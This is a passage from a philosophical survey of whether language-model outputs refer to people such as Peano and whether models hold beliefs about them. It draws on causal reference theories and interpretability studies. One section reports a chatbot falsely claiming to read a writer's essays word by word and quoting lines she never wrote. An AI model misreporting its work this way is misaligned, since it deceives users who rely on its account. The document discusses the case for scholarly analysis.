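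Baggio and Murphy offer *aboutness* in place of reference. A model's text can be about electrons in the sense that it has the subject matter it would have had if a person had written it. Readers could then assess the biography of Peano for truth without supposing that the model or its words refer to him. This brings the two sides closer than their vocabulary suggests, since Mandelkern and Linzen get most of what they wanted if a sentence can be about Peano and false because of what he did or didn't do. Aboutness is much less useful to someone who wants to attribute *de re* beliefs to models. On the internalist view, a text can have a subject matter whatever produced it, but thinking about Peano requires mental structures that models lack.

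### Using words in the same way

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Mitchell Green accepts Koch's conclusion but not his reason for it. Koch wrote that developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training texts do. Green finds this implausible because a model represents words as long lists of numbers, derived from how words are distributed in a huge body of text, and people do not appear to learn language that way. People can also do things with words that models may not be able to do, such as looking at a beach ball and calling it red, or apologising. Green says that a model cannot do the former and that Koch does not credit models with the abilities needed to apologise.

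Koch replies that he was comparing only what models and humans do with words. Developers design a model to imitate human usage as closely as possible, and it can do so by quite different means. It also doesn't matter whether the model can see the ball, since the causal theory is meant to cover speakers who can't perceptually identify the things they name. (Many current models do process images.) And a person who could not apologise could still talk about Peano. These replies seem right. Green allows that the argument might survive if Koch said "largely the same way".

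Green's own argument uses J. L. Austin's distinction between kinds of act. Someone performs a *phatic* act when he utters words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, whether or not he understands them. Uttering Green's Swahili sentence about the dog is an example. If the speaker understands the words, he also performs a *locutionary* act, and if he commits himself to what they say, he performs an *illocutionary* act, such as making a claim. Models have mastered grammar, so Green concludes that they perform at least phatic acts and that their words keep their usual meaning. Dust that happens to settle in the shape of the Swahili sentence contains no words, because grammar had no influence on how it fell. This approach also covers words such as "if" and "every", which nobody attached to an object in a baptism.

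Besides objecting that a phatic act requires an intention, Koch gives a counterexample. A speaker makes up a name at random, "Buguhajorishka", and somebody unknown to him happens to have that name. The speaker has not referred to that person, even though his English grammar is perfect. Green could say that the speaker invented a new word and didn't use the stranger's name at all. But the word is new because he didn't get it from anyone who used it for the stranger. So for names, Green seems to need a causal chain as well.

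Causal chains can also lead from one name to more than one person. Some training texts use "Aristotle" for the philosopher and others use it for the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Green thinks the name is ambiguous in the model's output, as it is in English. A sentence about the doctrine of the four causes concerns the philosopher, and one about Jackie Onassis concerns the magnate. Where the context doesn't decide, there may be no fact about which man the name refers to. Occasional ambiguity does little to weaken the claim that the words refer. Merging the two men, as Ralph did with Ortcutt and Wyman, would be a more serious problem for a belief. On Green's account this issue does not arise, because a phatic act requires no understanding and so gives no reason to attribute a belief about either man.

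### Posts as data

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler concludes, against Koch, that no chain of communication passes through training. He thinks training uses internet posts as data about which words follow which, just as someone could count how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer without caring that both men were expressing propositions.

Wheeler supports this partly with ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works. The answers are a reasonable outline of training, but they can't settle the philosophical question, and one of them favours Koch's view. According to that answer, the statistical dependencies in the network preserve, without any explicit intention, the same causal continuity that secures reference for human speakers.

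The comparison with counting is also weaker than it looks. We can't learn what Kant was discussing from the number of times he wrote "and". But the words a model learns to predict around "Peano" depend on what people wrote about Peano, which depends largely on Peano. If he had been born in Vienna, people would have written that, and the model would give a different answer about his birthplace. So a causal path leads from the man to the answer, even if training treats the posts only as data. Wheeler can still deny that this path is a chain of *communication*, since nobody reads the posts as messages during training.

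Wheeler thinks a model's output can be true or false, but he attributes this to its designers' purposes. When a thermostat displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", it displays a truth, though it intends nothing, because people designed it to state the temperature. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them in particular, though nobody at the bank has either in mind. ChatGPT's designers likewise wanted a system that gives true and relevant answers, and they largely succeeded. If an exact duplicate of the model came into existence by accident, its output would state no truths, because nobody would have designed it for a purpose.

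Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give a reason to doubt that designers' purposes can do this. Their argument applies to Wheeler, though they are not replying to him. Engineers who write a weather-report program decide which data it will put into words, and by what rules. Nobody decides the content of a chatbot's answers in that way. When ChatGPT writes "those pieces" about a user's essays, no designer has decided that it should mention the essays or that these are the right words for them.

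In the bank example, one of the Samuels filled in a form, and the bank's records connect the name in the message to him. A designer who has never thought about Peano has only the training text to connect the name "Peano" to the man. Wheeler agrees that the output would have no meaning if people had not meant something by their posts. So the designers' purpose might explain why the output counts as stating something, and the posts might explain why it is about Peano.

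Wheeler's account is awkward for anyone who wants to attribute *de re* beliefs to models. He thinks a model handles names roughly as Searle's cluster theory describes, using detailed descriptions to work out who is meant. If those descriptions also determined whom a name refers to, a model that associated "Peano" only with the incompleteness proof would be thinking of Gödel, if it were thinking of anyone.

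### The dominant source of the information

Some systems have no use for names but still seem to produce results about particular people. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) discusses an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, that scores loan applicants. It receives a large amount of data about Lucie, from her income to her social media activity, and returns 550, a very poor score. Her name plays little part in the calculation, so the result may mean only that *someone* with all these characteristics is a high risk. In that case it is about whoever fits the data, and if some of the data are wrong, it may be about nobody.

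Cappelen and Dever suggest treating the data as a mental file and adopting an idea from Gareth Evans. As with Recanati's file on Mont Blanc, what matters is where the information came from. Lucie's file may contain information from several sources, and the *dominant* one determines the reference. Dominance is not simply a matter of quantity, because some information carries more weight. They propose roughly the following principle:

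> A system can denote x if x is the dominant causal source of a set of information that went into its training.

Taken literally, this doesn't fit Lucie, because SmartCredit trained on old cases and received her data only when she applied. It fits a language model better, because much of the information about Peano in the training text came originally from Peano, by way of many writers. If a few texts credit him with the incompleteness proof, that information came from Gödel, but it is a small part of the information about Peano. The model could therefore denote Peano and still be wrong about him.

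The dominant source can change. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Many years later another man settles there, and the older villagers take him for the youth and call him "Turnip". At first most of what they associate with the name comes from the youth. As they see more of the newcomer, he becomes the dominant source, and eventually the name refers to him. Cappelen and Dever think new data could change the reference of a program's output in the same way.

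The principle may conflict with Mandelkern and Linzen's verdict on Luke, or on a model that had seen only his article. The article reports only that somebody proved incompleteness in 1931, and that information goes back to Gödel, by way of a careless writer. If Gödel is therefore the dominant source, "Peano" would denote him. Koch's version of Evans's theory can avoid this result. He suggests that a name in a model's output refers to the dominant source of the information that the *writers* of the training text associate with it, and the article's writer presumably had other information about Peano. But this version relies on the writers' files, whereas anyone who thinks the model itself has beliefs would want the file to be in the model.

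Cappelen and Dever also hold that dominance depends on the interests of the people interpreting the system, who should interpret it in whatever way gives them the most knowledge. Suppose a program that forecasts the American economy gradually comes to concentrate on figures from California. On their view, whether its forecasts are then about America or California depends partly on which interpretation would teach its users more. That may be acceptable for a forecasting tool, but it is much harder to accept for beliefs, because a change in users' interests alone could then change whom a model's belief was about.

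Even so, the principle helps a defender of *de re* belief more than the other accounts do, because it ties a whole body of information, not just a word, to a particular thing. It can apply to Peano only if the model keeps information about him together, which depends on how the model stores names.

### Ordinary meaning without a mind

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered that it was reading every word and quoted lines she had not written. Stone and Stojnić point out that complaints about this exchange take the chatbot's sentences at face value. "I am actually reading them" was false only if it had its ordinary meaning, and the quotations were fabricated only if they purported to come from her essays.

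They describe the philosophical problem as a conflict between three claims:

1. What chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

A *communicative intention*, in the sense introduced by the philosopher Paul Grice, is an intention to affect what an audience thinks, partly by getting the audience to recognise that very intention. Stone and Stojnić support claim 3 by arguing that chatbot training favours texts that human raters would like, and that nothing guarantees it will favour texts that express any particular proposition. Sceptics such as Ostertag doubt claim 1. Stone and Stojnić reject claim 2, and they think they can do so without revising the theory of human language. On their view, meaning depends on social conventions, and even people often produce words whose meaning differs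 from what they had in mind.

One of their examples is a doctor who wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and says "She should receive her medication in two hours." But his watch stopped an hour ago, at four, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. So the nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven and can rightly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. It would be absurd to say that his sentence had no meaning because it didn't match his intention.

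The example shows that words can mean something other than what the speaker intends, but not that they can have meaning when nobody intends anything, because the doctor did intend to talk about a patient and a time. The page in the broken photocopier is a closer parallel, though the biographer meant those words when writing them. A chatbot's output also derives from words that people once meant, so Stone and Stojnić may not need a case in which nobody ever intended anything.

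They hold that output can be meaningful without mental states or rationality, and they set aside whether a chatbot itself means anything by what it produces. If they are right, "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" is a false sentence about Peano whether a chatbot or Luke sends it. Someone who denies that chatbots have any beliefs can consistently accept this. A defender of *de re* belief therefore needs independent evidence that the model believes what the sentence expresses. With that evidence, the belief would presumably be about Peano.

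## How models represent individuals, and how people do

Someone with beliefs about Peano keeps what she has heard about him in a mental file, separate from what she has heard about Gödel. If a language model has beliefs about Peano, something in the network should likewise group its information about him and keep it separate from information about others. Developers don't build in such a mechanism, so the model would have to learn it in training. Researchers look for it by tracing how the network processes names and by altering the network's internal numbers to see how the output changes.

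### From a name to the next word

Software first splits the prompts "The mathematician Peano was" and "My aardvark Peano was" into tokens. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) describe a common method, in which the library of tokens starts with single characters and grows by merging sequences that often occur together. A library built from English text is therefore likely to include "ea" but not "aa". Because merging depends on frequency rather than meaning, "Jackson" may become "Ja", "ck" and "son". We will assume that "Peano" becomes "Pe" and "ano".

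Each token in the library has a *starting vector*, a long list of numbers that training has adjusted. Coelho Mollo and Millière (*The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023) explain that tokens which occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The starting vectors for "Pe" and "ano" are the same in both prompts, so at this stage they don't distinguish the mathematician from the aardvark.

That changes as the network passes the vectors through its layers. In each layer, an *attention* step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The network computes three further lists of numbers from every vector: a query q, a key k and a value. The weight that token i gives to an earlier token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

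aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the queries and keys, and m runs over token i and every token before it. The network multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum to update token i's vector. Once "ano" has taken in information from "mathematician" or "aardvark", its vector differs between the two prompts. Vectors that attention has changed in this way are called *contextual states*. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, gives the example of "Paris", whose contextual state in a text about France differs from its state in a text about Texas.

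In most current models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Peano was my aardvark", the clue "aardvark" comes after the name, so it can't change the vector at the name. But the vectors at later tokens can combine the name with the clue, and the model's continuation depends on the last of these vectors.

Each layer also has a component that processes every vector separately and can work as a memory, adding one pattern to a vector when it detects another. In 2022 Dai and colleagues looked for stored facts by having an early model, BERT, fill in blanks in sentences. According to Rhee, they found "knowledge neurons" whose activity rose with the model's expression of a particular fact, and explored using these neurons to update or erase facts. Rhee stresses that different wordings can elicit the same fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

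At the last token, "was", the network compares its final state h with an output vector eₜ for every token t in the library, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

zₜ = h · eₜ + bₜ

p(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

The number bₜ is a fixed adjustment for each token. A token such as "Italian" should score well after "The mathematician Peano was" and much worse after "My aardvark Peano was".

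### One spelling, millions of bearers

Cappelen and Dever's principle is that a name in a model's output denotes the dominant causal source of the information behind it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has just one vector for the name "Muhammad", although millions of people share it. With so many Muhammads, there may be no dominant source, and the name would denote nobody. Or the dominant source may be a famous boxer, and the name would denote him even when the system is giving some other Muhammad his credit score.

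The homonym objection is true of the starting vector but false of the contextual states, on which the output depends. When a bank's system writes to an applicant, the text it is continuing contains his records, and the information in them came from him, not from the boxer. If we apply the principle to the state that produces the name on that occasion, the name refers to the applicant. People also start from a shared form, since "Muhammad" sounds the same whoever bears it. The objection therefore doesn't show that a model's names fail to refer.

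A narrower version of it survives. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a speaker, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and the one she is using determines what she has said, even if her words are ambiguous. If a model processes the same text twice, its states will be the same both times, so nothing inside it could make "bat" mean the animal on one occasion and the equipment on the other. "Bat" could still mean one of them, because the model's state may favour the same reading every time. If the state favours neither, there may be no fact about which is right, as Green allows for "Aristotle".

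Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if someone who has read about Peano later gives his name to her aardvark, she needs a second concept, and that concept explains her uses of the aardvark's name. They think that models can't do anything comparable. Their account of people suggests one way to test this: check whether distinct states inside a model separately control what it produces about distinct individuals.

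### Features for familiar names

Some of the evidence comes from *sparse autoencoders*, small additional networks that rewrite a model's vector as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified it, the model brought the bridge into its answers on other subjects. Rhee points out that the name reaches the model as several tokens, yet one feature corresponds to the bridge and not to gold, gates or bridges in general. Changing the feature changed the model's output, so the feature is more than a label researchers attached afterwards.

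Also in 2024, Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that separate known names from unknown ones. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes their method. They compiled a set of entities known to the model, such as Harry Potter, and a set of invented ones, such as "Jaime Vasquez". They took the vector at the last token of each name, decomposed it into features, and scored each feature by how well it separated the two sets. Some features responded to known names and others to unknown ones.

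More recent work examines what goes wrong when a model produces falsehoods. *HalluSAE* (2026) used about 131,000 features to detect false answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.93 on data like those used to develop it and 0.80 on unfamiliar kinds of data. One of the features corresponds to "entity confusion", in which the model mixes up individuals. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behave much the same with concepts that don't exist as with rare ones. Earlier studies had shown that models make up more about things that occur less often in their training text.

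None of this affects what a name refers to. If a user asks about a real but obscure Jaime Vasquez, the name in the answer can refer to that person even if it activates a feature for unknown names. The model represents rare and nonexistent things similarly, much as Leverrier thought about Neptune and Vulcan in similar ways, though only Neptune existed.

These findings are more relevant to belief. A model that has no information about Jaime Vasquez beyond his name is unlikely to have opinions about him, however fluently it describes his career. The bridge feature, by contrast, suggests that training can gather information about one thing in a form that the model uses across many contexts. A feature for familiarity alone would not show that, because people can find a name familiar without knowing whose it is.

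### Keeping people apart within a prompt

A prompt can also introduce people the model has stored nothing about. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can identify who loves pie, so it must *bind* Ann to pie. Earlier studies used short lists and found strong evidence that models do this by position. On this account, the model locates pie in the second clause and then retrieves the person in that clause, Ann.

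Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists. They ran a model on one prompt, copied the vector at its last token, and inserted it while the model was processing another prompt. In their example, the prompt that receives the vector says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The prompt that supplies it says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The answer after the transplant reveals what the vector contained:

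- "Jam" means that it contained a position, since Ann was in the second clause of the supplying prompt and jam is in the second clause of the receiving one.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name in the question, since Ann loves ale in the receiving prompt.
- "Pie" means that it pointed directly to the word "pie", the correct answer to the supplying prompt.

The researchers found all three mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and they tested two of the models on all ten tasks. In lists of twenty clauses, position mostly determined the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle, where some answers came from neighbouring clauses. For one model, a formula combining the three mechanisms closely matched the model's probabilities, scoring 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, slightly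 worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

A vector that pointed to "pie" would have had the same effect as one that already contained the answer, so the researchers tested which it was by using a supplying prompt whose correct answer, "cod", did not occur in the receiving prompt. The model did not answer "cod", which suggests that the vector contained a pointer with nothing to point to. When they repeated the transplant one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did answer "cod".

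The reference of "Ann" in the model's answer depends on whom the user was writing about, not on these mechanisms, so a model that assigns Joe's jam to Ann has said something false about Ann. The mechanisms do matter for belief, because keeping track of a clause is different from keeping track of a person. The experiments used only distinct names, so they don't show what would happen if the list contained two women called Ann. The positional mechanism could distinguish them, but a mechanism that relies on the name presumably could not. The mathematician and the aardvark raise the same difficulty.

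### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model trained on "A is B" often fails on "B is A". For example, a model that had learned to complete their invented sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" might still be unable to say who directed the film. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns against reading "A is B" literally. The problem extends beyond the word "is", and it concerns only cases where the reversed statement follows from the original. "Peano was a mathematician" does not imply that any given mathematician was Peano.

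*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves why this happens in a simplified model. Training on forward facts fills in the part of a weight matrix that leads from the first item to the second. The part that leads back stays at zero, so the right answer to the reversed question gets no advantage over the wrong ones.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that ordinary training still produces the failure and that a different kind of training can repair it. They showed their models many facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations are reversible, and withheld the reverse of some other facts for the test. Models given standard next-token training scored close to zero on the withheld reversals. The researchers then trained models to fill in hidden words. They did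 this with models like BERT, which read the words on both sides of a gap, and with an ordinary forward-reading model, which they gave a sentence with gaps followed by the complete sentence.

| Facts | Standard training | Filling gaps, reading both sides | Filling gaps, reading forward | Filling gaps, but never the first item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary symbols | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
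| Comparisons between nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that a model learned to get from the film to Daphne only if training sometimes required it to supply a name like hers. The models' vectors for a fact and its reverse were still far apart. A simple classifier also failed to find a consistent step from one to the other, though a more complicated relation might exist. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store two separate entries rather than one fact that they can use in both directions. Their results are less clear on whether the models group facts by individual. Vectors for facts with the same first item were closer together in the forward-reading model, but the classifier's results suggested that this grouping was stronger in the model that reads both sides.

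These were small models, with at most 4 billion parameters. The difficulty concerns facts stored in training, and models use a fact much more flexibly when it is in the prompt. Most of what people write about Peano also occurs in both orders, so a model's training data would include both "Peano's axioms" and "the axioms due to Peano".

The reversal curse doesn't affect reference either. A person who can't say who directed a film may still use the director's name correctly a moment later. The curse also isn't clear evidence against a mental file, because a file on Daphne could contain an entry for the film and yet be accessible only through her name. Identity statements are a more serious test. Someone who learns that the man in the brown hat is Ortcutt can use what she knows about either to draw conclusions about the other. If a model could do this in only one direction, it would be misleading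 to say simply that it believes them to be the same man.

### Meeting someone and keeping track of her

People build their files differently. Suppose Maria meets a woman called Ilse at a dinner and notices her face, her voice and her name. A week later Ilse telephones, and Maria recognises her voice before Ilse gives her name. Maria had thought Ilse was a dentist, but corrects her file when Ilse mentions her patients in intensive care. Months later Maria greets Ilse's twin sister as Ilse, discovers her mistake, and has to work out which of her recent memories are of the twin.

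Maria learned the name by meeting its bearer, so she can ground it in Devitt's sense, while a text-trained model learns every name from other people's words. This difference matters for introducing names but not for borrowing them. If contact through other people's words is enough for *de re* belief, the difference also doesn't matter for beliefs about Peano, since Maria has never met him either.

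Maria can also recognise Ilse in more than one way. Reference doesn't require this, since we can refer to Julius Caesar even though nobody alive could recognise his voice. It matters more for belief, because a thinker who can identify someone in several ways is less likely to mistake one person for two, as Ralph did. Many current models also take in images and sound, so this is no longer a difference between people and models in general. For a text-only model, the nearest equivalent is identifying the same person under different names and descriptions.

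People and models differ most in how they retain corrections. Maria's file changed during the telephone call and stayed changed. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, and a user's correction lasts only as long as it remains in the text the model is processing. Other software can save the correction and put it into later prompts, but it is then unclear what has the corrected belief. In a post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly ask whether the content in a system with external memory and tools belongs to the model, to a temporary state of the whole system, or to one of its parts. How long a correction lasts has little effect on reference, except when a name changes its bearer after training ends, but it clearly matters for belief, because we expect a believer to keep what she learns.

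Hattiangadi and Schoubye also emphasise that a model may give inconsistent answers to the same question, because software picks each token partly at random. A person's choice of words varies too, but the alternatives usually express the same thought. The model's inconsistency is a reason to doubt that it has a settled belief, but not that its names refer, since "Peano was born in Italy" and "Peano was born in Austria" conflict only if both are about the same man.

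Splitting names into tokens has no bearing on reference or belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that splitting destroys information about which units have meaning, but the bridge feature suggests that a model can recover it.

### When a vector is about something

Experiments can show that a state affects a model's output about the Golden Gate Bridge, but not whether the state is *about* the bridge. Stevan Harnad raised this problem for older AI systems, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters and never to the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same problem for the vectors in language models.

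They use "grounding" in a broader sense than Devitt, who reserves it for events such as seeing and naming a thing. They distinguish the connection between a representation and its object (*referential grounding*) from connections to the senses, to other words, to a body of knowledge, and to what other speakers understand. They think that only referential grounding can solve the problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of their paper, gives two conditions for it:

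1. The state stands in an appropriate causal and informational relation to the thing.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

The first condition alone is too weak. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but nobody would say they represent it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same objection to causal accounts of reference, since not every effect represents its cause. The second condition answers this objection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is why hearts persisted. The noise it makes also carries information about its rhythm, but only as a by-product. Similarly, a state in a network has the function of carrying information if training kept the state *because* it carried that information. A function also allows for error, because a state can fail to do what training selected it to do.

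A model can meet the first condition through the causal path that runs from Peano, through what people wrote about him, to its parameters. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training that follows text prediction. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, the training tends to preserve states that help it answer truthfully, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. They argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict moves in a board game developed internal states that track the positions of the pieces and affect the models' predictions.

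Their argument is stronger for board games than for Peano. Which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are, so a state that tracks the pieces helps to predict moves. Predicting biographies depends on what people have written, so a state that tracked only what writers say about Peano would do as well as one that tracked Peano himself, and better where the writers are wrong. If most texts credit him with discovering the axioms first, the model predicts them better by repeating the mistake. Further training for accuracy favors tracking Peano himself only where the graders know more about him than the texts report.

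One objection to this is that a schoolchild also gets marks for agreeing with her teacher, and we don't conclude that her thoughts about Peano are about her teacher's opinions. But she could already think about people before she came to class, and whether the model has that ability is the question at issue. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

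If causes help to determine what a state is about, identical networks can have states about different things. So another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments need not threaten the first condition. They suppose that a community wrote exactly the same sentences as English speakers but meant something quite different by them. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on the English speakers' texts. They use this to argue, against Lederman and Mahowald's comparison with a photocopier, that a model is not sensitive to what words mean. But Burge's Alfred would also have been in the same internal state if he had been thinking about the other apple.

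A model that met both conditions would have an internal state about Peano as well as names that refer, and that state could help explain what the model produces. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that this doesn't imply that the model has a mind, understands language or is conscious. They also suggest that the content of such a state may not match any human concept, so a state that developed in training on texts about Peano might group him with other things in a way no person would.

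### Referential profiles

Rhee accepts that a causal chain can connect a model's words to the things they name, but thinks it doesn't explain how the model uses a name appropriately in different contexts. He proposes that reference takes the form of a *referential profile*, a set of dispositions to tell a thing from others, draw inferences about it, accept corrections, and keep talking about it. A speaker's profile for Paris may include the Louvre, the Seine and a childhood holiday, and only some of these matter in a given conversation. Two people can talk about the city without sharing any images or memories, as long as their profiles overlap enough.

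On Rhee's account, people form profiles through perception, memory and feeling as well as language, while a model can only inherit them from text. Training turns patterns in people's writing into weights, and a prompt then activates the relevant part of the profile. Rhee treats the bridge feature and the knowledge neurons as evidence for such inherited profiles. He concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, but not human reference or understanding.

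The proposal usefully describes how a thinker keeps track of something, and the experiments on features, binding and reversal can be read as tests of how much of a profile a model has. It is less convincing as an account of reference. Rhee describes the reference of "Paris" as many routes converging on one city. But Luke, who has read only the one-sentence article about Peano, has hardly any routes, and the best of them leads to Gödel. If his profile determined whom he was talking about, he would be talking about Gödel, which is the old problem for the description theory. Rhee could answer that the profile belongs to the whole community and not to Luke, but then Luke's reference depends mostly on the chain connecting him to the community.

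Profiles also don't distinguish a change of aspect from a change of bearer. Rhee lists the capital of France, the city of the Louvre and the town in Texas as different profiles that the word "Paris" can activate. The first two concern the same city, and the third concerns a different place. In a model, switching from the first profile to either of the others changes a contextual state, and nothing guarantees that the switch to the Texas town is the larger change. The two switches differ in where the information came from, since people in France wrote about one place and people in Texas about another. A model that confused the two places would have mixed information from both.

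## From a name that refers to a belief about its bearer

If names in a model's output inherit their reference, a short argument seems to lead from there to a *de re* belief:

1. The name "Peano" in the model's output refers to Peano.
2. The model stores information under that name and uses it to produce its answers.
3. So the model has beliefs about Peano.

The parrot that says "Peano was Italian" satisfies line 1 but not line 2, because it has no information about Peano to use. Large models seem to satisfy both lines, but so does the contacts list on a phone. The owner enters Ilse's birthday under "Ilse", and the phone displays a reminder on that date every year. The name refers to Ilse, and the phone uses the information stored under it, yet few people would say that the phone has a belief about her.

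Line 2 is therefore too weak. The model must store and use the information as a believer would, and the information must be about the name's bearer, not just about the name or whoever happens to fit the information. How a believer stores and uses information depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three accounts of belief

According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well, and what happens inside the system is not directly relevant. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, stress that beliefs and desires are attributed together. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. If she liked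 getting wet, taking the umbrella would be evidence of some other belief.

Interpretationists need some way to exclude the phone. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use Daniel Dennett's condition that attributing mental states must predict what happens more efficiently than describing the mechanism does. The phone fails this condition because "it shows the reminder when the date matches" is already simple and predicts everything. A language model may meet it, because nobody can predict the model's answers by working through billions of numbers. Someone who assumes it believes Peano was Italian, however, can predict what it will answer about his nationality and which list of mathematicians it will put him on.

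On *representationalism*, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a system that believes Peano was Italian must have an internal state that represents Peano as Italian and plays the right causal role, because behaviour alone is not enough for belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives four tests for such states. They should be true where we would expect the system to get things right. They should be consistent, so that a model with a state for "Peano was Italian" does not also have one for "Peano was Austrian". They should occur across different subjects, and they should typically help to produce the output. The phone's record of Ilse's birthday produces one message a year, but the phone does not detect a conflict if its owner enters her again with another date.

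A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is not a belief by this standard either. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between concepts, propositions, and attitudes to propositions. A system might believe the proposition that the bridge is large, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have the goal of making it true.

Chalmers also describes an experiment that comes closer to belief. Meng and colleagues found the layers of an early model, GPT-J, that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered them so that it produced "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. This is some evidence that the researchers had changed something like a belief about the tower, and not just one string of words. But the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the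 Eiffel Tower", which a person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome could presumably have done.

Chalmers proposes a way around the dispute over minds. A system can have what he calls *generalised propositional attitudes* whether or not it has a mind. These include goals and states that represent the world as being a certain way. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. By this standard the phone presumably represents Ilse's birthday, and line 2 hardly needs strengthening. But the conclusion is then weaker, because a model could have such an attitude about Peano without believing anything in the sense that Luke does. Chalmers thinks that there are several notions of belief, and that disputes over which one is really belief are at least partly verbal.

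Chalmers wants researchers to build systems that log a model's generalised attitudes over time, but such a log could lose a *de re* belief. The content of an attitude may depend on the environment, as Putnam's Twin Earth suggests. Chalmers says that an interpreter can usually replace a word such as "water" with an associated description, such as "the clear liquid around here", without losing much explanatory power. If the interpreter did the same with "Peano", the log might read "The mathematician who first discovered the axioms was Italian". That belief is general, and it is false if Dedekind discovered the axioms first, whereas the belief about Peano is true. Chalmers also suggests giving the interpreter the relevant facts about the environment as well as the network, which would preserve the belief about Peano.

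### Sixteen questions about each case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested whether attributing beliefs to language models predicts their behaviour. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and whether one condition in a social science experiment would produce a higher average result than the other.

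For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the thing was, either as a number or by a choice among five options. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these presented four problems in three ways: as a threshold of probability at which to act, as a bet, or as a comparison of the costs of two kinds of error. Consider a bet that wins r points if the patient is ill and otherwise loses one. If the probability of illness is p, the bet is worth taking when pr > 1 − p, that is, when

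p > 1 / (r + 1)

So a bet that wins two points, a threshold of one third, and an instruction to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm all call for the same choice.

The researchers then asked whether a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could account for all 16 answers. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that

log[P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))] = αⱼ + βⱼ · log[z / (1 − z)], with βⱼ > 0

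A higher degree of belief makes "yes" more likely, and αⱼ and βⱼ determine the degree of belief at which the answer changes from no to yes and how sharply it changes. The researchers estimated z for a new case from the model's probability judgments and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgments.

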